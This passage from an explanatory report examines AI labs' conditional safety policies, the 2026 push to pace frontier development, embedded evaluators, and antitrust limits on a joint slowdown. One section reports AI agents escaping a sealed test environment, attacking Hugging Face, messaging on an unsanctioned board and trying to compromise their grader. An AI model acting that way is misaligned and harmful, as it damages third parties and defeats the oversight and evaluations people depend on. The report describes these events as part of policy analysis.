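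Because the clause requires a firm to stay safer than its rival, only the more careful firm may loosen its safeguards, so two firms cannot use the clause to undercut each other in turn. But a competitor that never joined the pact could still determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Suppose three labs have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and an outsider releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 2. This requirement would allow all three labs to drop to 3. Only the condition about overall risk would keep them higher, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

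Google DeepMind has a looser version, without OpenAI's conditions. When it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats "the marginal risk added by our external deployment" as probably low. The February 2025 version had already warned that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar rules.

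Google DeepMind reasons that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is the assurance game from the four-firm example. If a terrorist can get the same help from a careless rival's model, one firm's refusal achieves little. The argument is weaker when each careless lab adds a danger of its own, for instance by losing control of its system. Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this difference. When it assesses safeguards on a model that could greatly speed up AI research, the considerations it lists do not include the safeguards on rivals' models. But it may still judge its security for the model's weights adequate because that security matches its rivals'.

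### Anthropic's new conditions for a pause

Anthropic had made a firmer promise, which did not depend on what its rivals did. In 2024 it described its policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful firms would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

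Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The table lists these promises, a weaker one about copying rivals' safeguards, and the case that Anthropic leaves open.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
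| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor cannot show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

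A pause would be most expensive in the last situation, but Anthropic still sets conditions on going ahead. If its case relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, it must compare itself with those competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would otherwise make the decision, but in this case it needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors when version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026.

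People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One commenter replied that the old policy clearly read as unconditional, which made the change "massive". The commenter has the stronger argument. Reserving the right to revise a promise is different from writing a condition into it, because other people plan around the promise as it stands.

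A better argument for the change is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this among the justifications for the new policy. A lab may describe a danger more honestly if admitting it doesn't force the lab to stop.

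Whether the new policy breaks Anthropic's Seoul promise is harder to settle. Anthropic now allows itself to proceed even when it considers the risk from the industry's models to be high, which is difficult to reconcile with a pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its threshold. But the Seoul signers set their own thresholds and kept the right to change their approach, as long as they explained why in public. Anthropic did so, which makes it hard to show that it broke the promise.

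### Conditional cooperation or permission to defect?

A supporter of these clauses would call them conditional cooperation, the kind that sustained restraint in the repeated game. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors partly fits that description. If every frontier lab made the same promise and could verify the others' safeguards, the result would resemble an assurance contract.

A critic would call these clauses permission to defect, because each firm decides for itself whether its rivals have fallen short and may benefit from deciding that they have. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's lapse before it can use its clause, so doubt favours restraint. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only when it has strong evidence about every relevant one, which leaves it free to continue when it is unsure. As in the assurance game, each extra rival adds to the doubt. Two careful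 labs with Anthropic's policy could both go ahead with weaker safeguards because neither could see how careful the other was.

OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, in that it covers when OpenAI may loosen its safeguards but includes no promise to restore them if the rival improves. A player following tit-for-tat would return to restraint as soon as the other side did.

An honest lab and an opportunistic one could publish the same policy, so readers can't tell from the wording alone which kind of lab wrote it. An honest lab would name the careless rival and publish its evidence before loosening its own safeguards, then tighten them again once the rival tightened its own. The best evidence of honesty would be a commercially damaging delay by a lab that was ahead. Anthropic has promised to wait if it is ahead, but an opportunistic lab would find reasons to doubt its lead.

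Outside reviewers could help establish some of this. Anthropic has promised an external review whenever it reports on a highly capable model and withholds information that matters to judging the risk. But reviewers would need access to both companies to confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's.

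## What came of the 2026 call to slow frontier AI development together?

In the autumn of 2026, outside reviewers gained access to two rival labs after a day of public promises. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. By late November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had signed up evaluators, but the essay's aim, a shared limit on the speed of development, was still only a proposal.

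### The attack and the essay

In July, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped their sealed environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

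Employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, and Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed it. Amodei took up the phrase in September and added a plan. He gave two reasons for acting. He thought a more capable swarm could repeat the attack on a catastrophic scale, perhaps within six to twelve months. He also said that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

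Amodei wants to slow development without halting training. He thinks the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense because AI models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. If he is right, a year of delay is worth more now than it was in 2023. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the safety threshold rises steadily, does not account for this difference.

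His plan has three steps. First, every frontier lab would host embedded evaluators, who would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight list what such limits might cover, including the computing power used for training and the use of AI to improve AI. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

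The replies were supportive but not very specific. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the first step. Hassabis approved of the direction but said that the details needed working through. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk was therefore endorsing slower releases rather than the slower development Amodei had asked for.

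### Solo pauses and shared promises

Most of the pauses and pledges of 2026 did not depend on what rivals did, so they were not part of a collective slowdown. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and paused work on Astra, its next-generation model. It later shelved a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, also paused some of its work.

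Neither firm waited for the other to pause too. OpenAI had enough reason to pause alone because it had a great deal to lose from a second attack. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general said the July attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A firm that pauses for such a reason can resume once it thinks it has fixed its own problem, whatever its rivals are doing.

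Altman's promise to host evaluators was a response to a rival, but it did not limit the speed of development, since a lab can host evaluators and still train its next model as fast as it can.

| Event in 2026 | Did it limit the speed of development? | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | Yes, for a time | No |
| Anthropic's promise to host evaluators | No | No |
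| OpenAI's promise to host evaluators | No | It followed Anthropic's but set no condition |
| White House accord | No | Six firms signed together, but it binds none of them |
| Second step of Amodei's plan | It would | Yes |

The White House accord of 29 September looks most like a pact, because the firms signed a common text. President Trump signed with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. According to the newsletter AI Central, the 308-word document describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

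None of the accord's four layers concerns the pace of development. It uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central complains that every signatory already had such controls, and that its terms fell short of what the labs had publicly demanded earlier in the month.

The accord may still have had some effect. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge, which went much further. A weak joint promise can give a firm an easier standard to meet than the stronger promise it made alone.

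### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

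Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks with METR told Reuters that the company became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic did not offer everyone the same terms, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs the company's approval before it publishes.

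OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic (see table).

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
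| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, the systems that monitor for it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |

Two of these assignments have short fixed terms, although Amodei had asked for ongoing access. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

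Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators at OpenAI seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

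OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The arrangement is a reasonable first attempt at testing safeguards, and OpenAI chose credible evaluators voluntarily. But it would be a poor way to check whether labs were keeping a pact. A lab that wanted to hide a training run would leave it out of the evaluators' assigned scope, and the evaluators would most likely learn of it from an employee who had not cleared the conversation in advance.

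Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators embedded in their companies, and experts told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks do not choose their supervisors. The labs also decide what the evaluators study. None of the four evaluators at OpenAI is assigned to measure how fast the company is developing more capable models, although an agreement on the pace of development would depend on that measurement.

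### Did development slow down?

METR has made such a measurement at Anthropic, in a review that began before the embedded evaluators arrived. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before.

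The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

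Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other labs' models. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. In informal polls, employees put their own productivity at about twelve times what it would be without AI, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

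Infobae ran a headline saying that Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) draws a similar contrast. METR's figure cannot show whether Amodei's call had any effect, because more than ten of the twelve months it covers came before his essay. If Anthropic had been improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate and then made no progress between 12 September and the end of METR's review on 29 October, its average for the year would still have been about 1.7. If it had slowed by a fifth instead, the average would have been about 1.85. Both figures are well inside METR's margin of error.

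Anthropic's actions in those weeks do not suggest a sharp change of course. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and by early November it had published a technical report on another model, Haiku 5.5. Inside the company, training runs for three more models finished in July, August to September, and September to October. None of this breaks Amodei's promise, since he had said that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast".

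That wording makes the promise hard to test. If two labs both improve their models at 1.9 times the old rate, but one is going as fast as it can and the other could have reached 2.5 times, their results look the same from outside. Even with good data, nobody could check a promise to slow down without an agreed speed or limit on training, and the essay that started the campaign set neither.

Another problem with a public index is that it covers only models the public can use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old rate. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh worried about this kind of hidden progress. It also weakens Musk's idea of restraint, because if labs keep their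 best models from customers but let their own researchers use them, the models will keep speeding up development.

METR's figure also bears on Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, which apply only to models that could double the 2018–2024 rate of progress. METR found roughly a doubling, but relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the rate in that period. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. METR is more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning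 threshold.

If Anthropic does have such a model, whether it must delay depends largely on what models its competitors have. METR's review cannot show what those models are, and OpenAI has not published a comparable review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would soon report where it stood against its policy.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but feared that the details would show others how to go faster. Labs in a pact would have the same difficulty. They could avoid it if they trusted an evaluator enough to accept its verdict on whether a member had kept to the limit, without seeing the evidence. METR now has some access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle play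 this role, but it would need much wider access at OpenAI.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the firms calling for safety rules would benefit most from them. The accord says its measures may eventually make sense as law. AI Central argues that if Congress copied them, the six signatories would already comply, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to build the same teams and committees from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise described the labs' safety campaign as a moat to keep competitors out. His agency was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies when the firms signed the accord.

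Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries more about who sets the rules than about the rules themselves. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation to change the incentives. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not think the industry should be trusted to police itself.

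A slowdown might also benefit the leading labs even without a new law. Olson's producers would all earn more if they cut output together, and labs might likewise earn more from each model if they replaced models less often. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure the labs, but a company that is behind could reasonably read it as a plan to keep the leaders ahead.

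Amodei replies that Anthropic makes sacrifices before asking others to. It committed to evaluators on its own, and he says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

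Those last two positions count in Amodei's favour, because they would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits. They don't resolve the point about compliance costs, because that depends on which developers the law would cover. A rule for only the most capable models would mainly burden the leading developers, while a rule that put the same duties on every developer would burden small ones most.

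David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow development voluntarily, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". That conclusion does not follow if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where even a lab that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would wait for a law. Refusing would be more suspicious in an assurance game, where each lab prefers to slow down if the others do.

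Better evidence comes from what a lab lets others publish about it. Anthropic let METR report that the company was accelerating while its chief executive called for a slowdown, which was embarrassing. This evidence is also inconclusive, since prospective investors may have welcomed the news.

Amodei has also left it unclear how much restraint he would want if everyone else agreed to it. At Davos in January he accepted that a pause by every competitor would be better for the world. In November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits and because he thinks it can be built safely. A universal pause would remove the first objection but not the other two. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant parties. Without an answer, the other labs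 cannot tell how much restraint Anthropic would agree to.

### The administration's grounds for refusing

Trump rejected the slowdown because he sees AI as a contest between countries. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley made the argument at greater length the day Amodei published his essay, warning that adversaries without the same qualms would catch up if American labs slowed down. The administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves instead, and the voluntary accord fits that approach.

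Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. He also hoped for "an extra year or two" for safety work. If the American lead were eight months, a pact among American labs could safely provide at most eight months of that time, and the rest would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. He therefore combines pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes.

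Both men want the United States to stay ahead, but Amodei would give up part of the lead for safety, while Trump's remark implies the country should give up none of it. Trump's position is hard to defend if the lead is large and the danger comes from the leading models, as it did in July, but it is stronger if the lead is small or nobody can measure it. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead, and Mowshowitz also believes the lead is larger than Amodei says.

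Chinese state media also criticized the proposal. *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, which is understandable because Amodei's plan includes tighter export controls. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded, but the hotline does not slow AI development.

The administration's refusal also affects the second step of the plan, which concerns companies. Amodei says some forms of coordination between the labs would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver, so a government that does not want a slowdown could prevent one by withholding its help.

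## Does competition law forbid AI firms to agree to slow down?

The labs need more help from the government for some agreements than for others. American competition law already lets rivals warn each other about attacks and do safety research together. An agreement to develop models more slowly is much riskier legally, because to a customer it looks like a cartel cutting output.

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or rigging bids, are illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the court will not consider arguments that it was harmless or well meant. Judges assess most other agreements under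 the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefited competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Companies have good reasons not to test these limits. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and can collect all of it from any one member of the conspiracy. Plain cartels are also crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years for them. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract, so a lab that kept to an unlawful pact could not sue one that broke it.

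### Why a speed limit resembles a cartel

An agreement between competitors to restrict output is normally illegal per se. According to Holland & Knight, a court could put a pacing agreement in this category because it would limit the quantity, quality or pace of production. But when Olson's producers cut output to raise the price, fewer goods reached the market, whereas a lab that delays its next model can keep selling as many subscriptions to the current one. Its customers lose the improvement. Courts have decided far fewer cases about slower innovation than about prices and quantities, so a judge might want to examine a pacing agreement's effects before condemning it.

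In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called limits on price and output "paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade". It still applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limit on televised college football, because teams cannot compete unless they agree on some rules, but the NCAA lost. AI labs would find it hard to argue that they need to agree on a slowdown in order to compete, since each can build and sell a model without any rule about how fast its rivals may go.

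Whether a pact is legal also depends on its form. Holland & Knight distinguishes between a promise to slow development jointly and a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each firm sets its own timetable. Courts are more tolerant of a restriction that a genuine joint project needs. For example, labs building a shared containment system might defend an agreement not to run certain dangerous tests until the system was ready. A general agreement to slow development would be much harder to defend as part of joint research.

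Good motives are not a defence to a per se offence. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers relied on a 1982 decision that protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality. The Court replied that the lawyers, unlike the residents, stood to profit from their boycott. By the same reasoning, customers who leave a chatbot company for political reasons have a strong claim to constitutional protection, but labs that might earn more by slowing down together do not.

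### The engineers' safety defence

The Supreme Court came closest to ruling on a safety pact in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners on design and endanger the public, which is the same race to the bottom that Amodei describes.

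The Court held that the rule of reason does not support a defence based on the assumption that "competition itself is unreasonable", and it did not consider whether the society was right about engineers. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a court could consider only how the ban affected competition. A judge who followed this decision would not weigh a pact's safety benefit.

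Some safety rules can still be lawful. The Court accepted that ethical norms may promote competition, and a common safety test could do so if it helped customers compare models, which would give labs a reason to compete on safety. The Court also said that an industry with special reasons to limit competition should take them to Congress, which can write an exemption.

The opinion does not address a danger on the scale that the labs describe. The labs might argue that a disaster would destroy the market, so a pact that prevented one would preserve competition in the long run. But the engineers were also trying to prevent deaths, and the opinion makes no exception for cases where more lives are at stake.

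### From shared warnings to an agreed speed

Sharing data about threats is the safest kind of cooperation. A lab whose agents escape from a test environment can tell its rivals which flaw they used without revealing anything about its prices or plans. An article on the legal site Mondaq includes incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques in this category. But after Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

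Common tests are only slightly riskier, as long as each lab decides for itself what to do about the results. The danger is that some firms may write the tests to exclude others. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Their rival won damages, even though the steel makers said they were concerned about safety. Labs would face less legal risk if independent experts wrote the tests and newcomers had a say in them.

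Common release criteria go further, because a model that fails them stays off the market. In Holland & Knight's example, a developer whose model can exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need agreed safety certifications before training it further or releasing it. Labs still compete to meet the criteria first if the criteria address a specific danger and better safety work can satisfy them, but criteria that nobody knows how to meet amount to a joint pause. In either case, a promise to follow them is legally riskier than a published standard that each lab may adopt or ignore.

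Labs that agree on how fast to develop AI give up a decision that competition is supposed to leave to each of them. Such an agreement is the arrangement most likely to be illegal per se, but it could also do the most to end a race. The law is most permissive about arrangements such as warning rivals of software flaws, where labs are least tempted to defect because a lab gives up very little by sharing the warning.

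Labs can, however, slow down at the same time without agreeing to. American courts have long held that a firm may watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, even if they all behave alike as a result. A lab could publish its own policy, slow down, and speed up again if its rivals raced ahead, which is the conditional strategy that sustained restraint in the repeated game. But two labs that each expect the other to race cannot meet privately and agree to slow down, and a public offer such as "we will stop if you do" comes close to an invitation to collude.

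### The permissions that already exist

A firm that is unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The firm describes its plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2000 the department used this process to clear an electricity research institute's proposal to exchange information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a cybersecurity statement that set out the same approach for every industry. It covers technical information such as the signatures of an attack and ways to defend against it. As Mondaq points out, this doesn't settle whether firms may coordinate their output, capabilities or release dates.

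Neither document binds private plaintiffs or state governments, although a court may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. Congress has given joint research firmer protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which grew out of a 1984 law. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the agencies in time is liable for only actual damages, not triple damages. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, such as a promise not to train a larger model.

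Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest thing to a ready-made antitrust waiver. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between competitors to deal with a threat to national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. It is unclear whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify.

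| Route | Protection against federal agencies | Protection against private suits | Could it cover an agreed speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Yes, in practice | No | No |
| Business review letter | Yes, in practice, from the Justice Department | No | Only if the department accepted it |
| Research and production act | Rule of reason | Rule of reason, and actual damages only after notification | Very unlikely |
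| Defense Production Act | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if the president approved it |

The agencies had no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors when Amodei published his essay, because they had withdrawn the old ones in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) also describes the revision as still in progress in July. In September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI.

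New guidelines might not help an agreement to slow down much, even if they were generous. The old guidelines included several safety zones, one of which covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of the market. AI Central reports that a research group has proposed a 25 per cent threshold for joint research. A pact among the frontier labs would exceed any threshold of this kind. Labs in an assurance game need everyone to join, but each lab that joined would raise the pact's market share further above the threshold.

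### Carmakers that held back cleaner engines

Competition authorities have seen firms use cooperation on safety or pollution to do less about it. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and fitting smog-reducing equipment. They shared patents and, the department said, coordinated when they would introduce new devices. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent makers, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models. They settled in 1969 through a consent decree that banned such agreements, without admitting that they had made any.

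The European Commission found a similar agreement among German carmakers in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they reached an understanding on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car could drive between refills. They could have cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, but agreed not to compete by doing so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had defected and revealed the cartel.

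These carmakers held back pollution controls, whereas AI labs in a pacing agreement would hold back the technology that creates the danger. So the cases don't show that slowing AI would be illegal or harmful. They are a better guide to how a safety agreement can go wrong when its common minimum becomes a maximum. The Commission did not object when the German firms standardised the filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid, because that gave none of them a reason to clean less. Labs could likewise agree on how to report tests, but should leave each member free to be safer than the rest.

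### Could European law allow more?

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on technical development. An agreement among AI firms to slow development would fit that description. But Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only restrictions indispensable to achieving these benefits, and not allow the firms to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

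In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let manufacturers with about 95 per cent of European washing machine sales agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It calculated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, who would also save on electricity. The manufacturers could still compete on price and features. AI labs that agreed to withhold a dangerous capability could argue in the EU that the benefit to society justified their agreement, an argument that American judges have ruled out.

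But the companies would need to put numbers on the safety benefit. Suppose a pact deprives each subscriber of improvements worth €100 a year and cuts their own risk of death by one in 50,000 a year. If a life is worth €10 million, the reduction in risk is worth €200 and subscribers gain overall. If the cut is one in 200,000, it is worth only €50 and they lose. People who do not use AI would also be safer, but under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, wider benefits count only as far as they reach consumers in the affected market. Companies claiming the exemption must prove they meet its conditions, and nobody can yet estimate the risk this precisely.

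European law could also expose whoever checks compliance to fines. The Commission twice fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that helped chemical companies run their cartels, although it sold no chemicals itself. An evaluator that told labs whether a rival had kept to an illegal agreement to slow down might be treated the same way, so permission from the authorities is important for evaluators as well as labs.

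### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok. They filed in federal court in northern California and want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money than competition would have given them.

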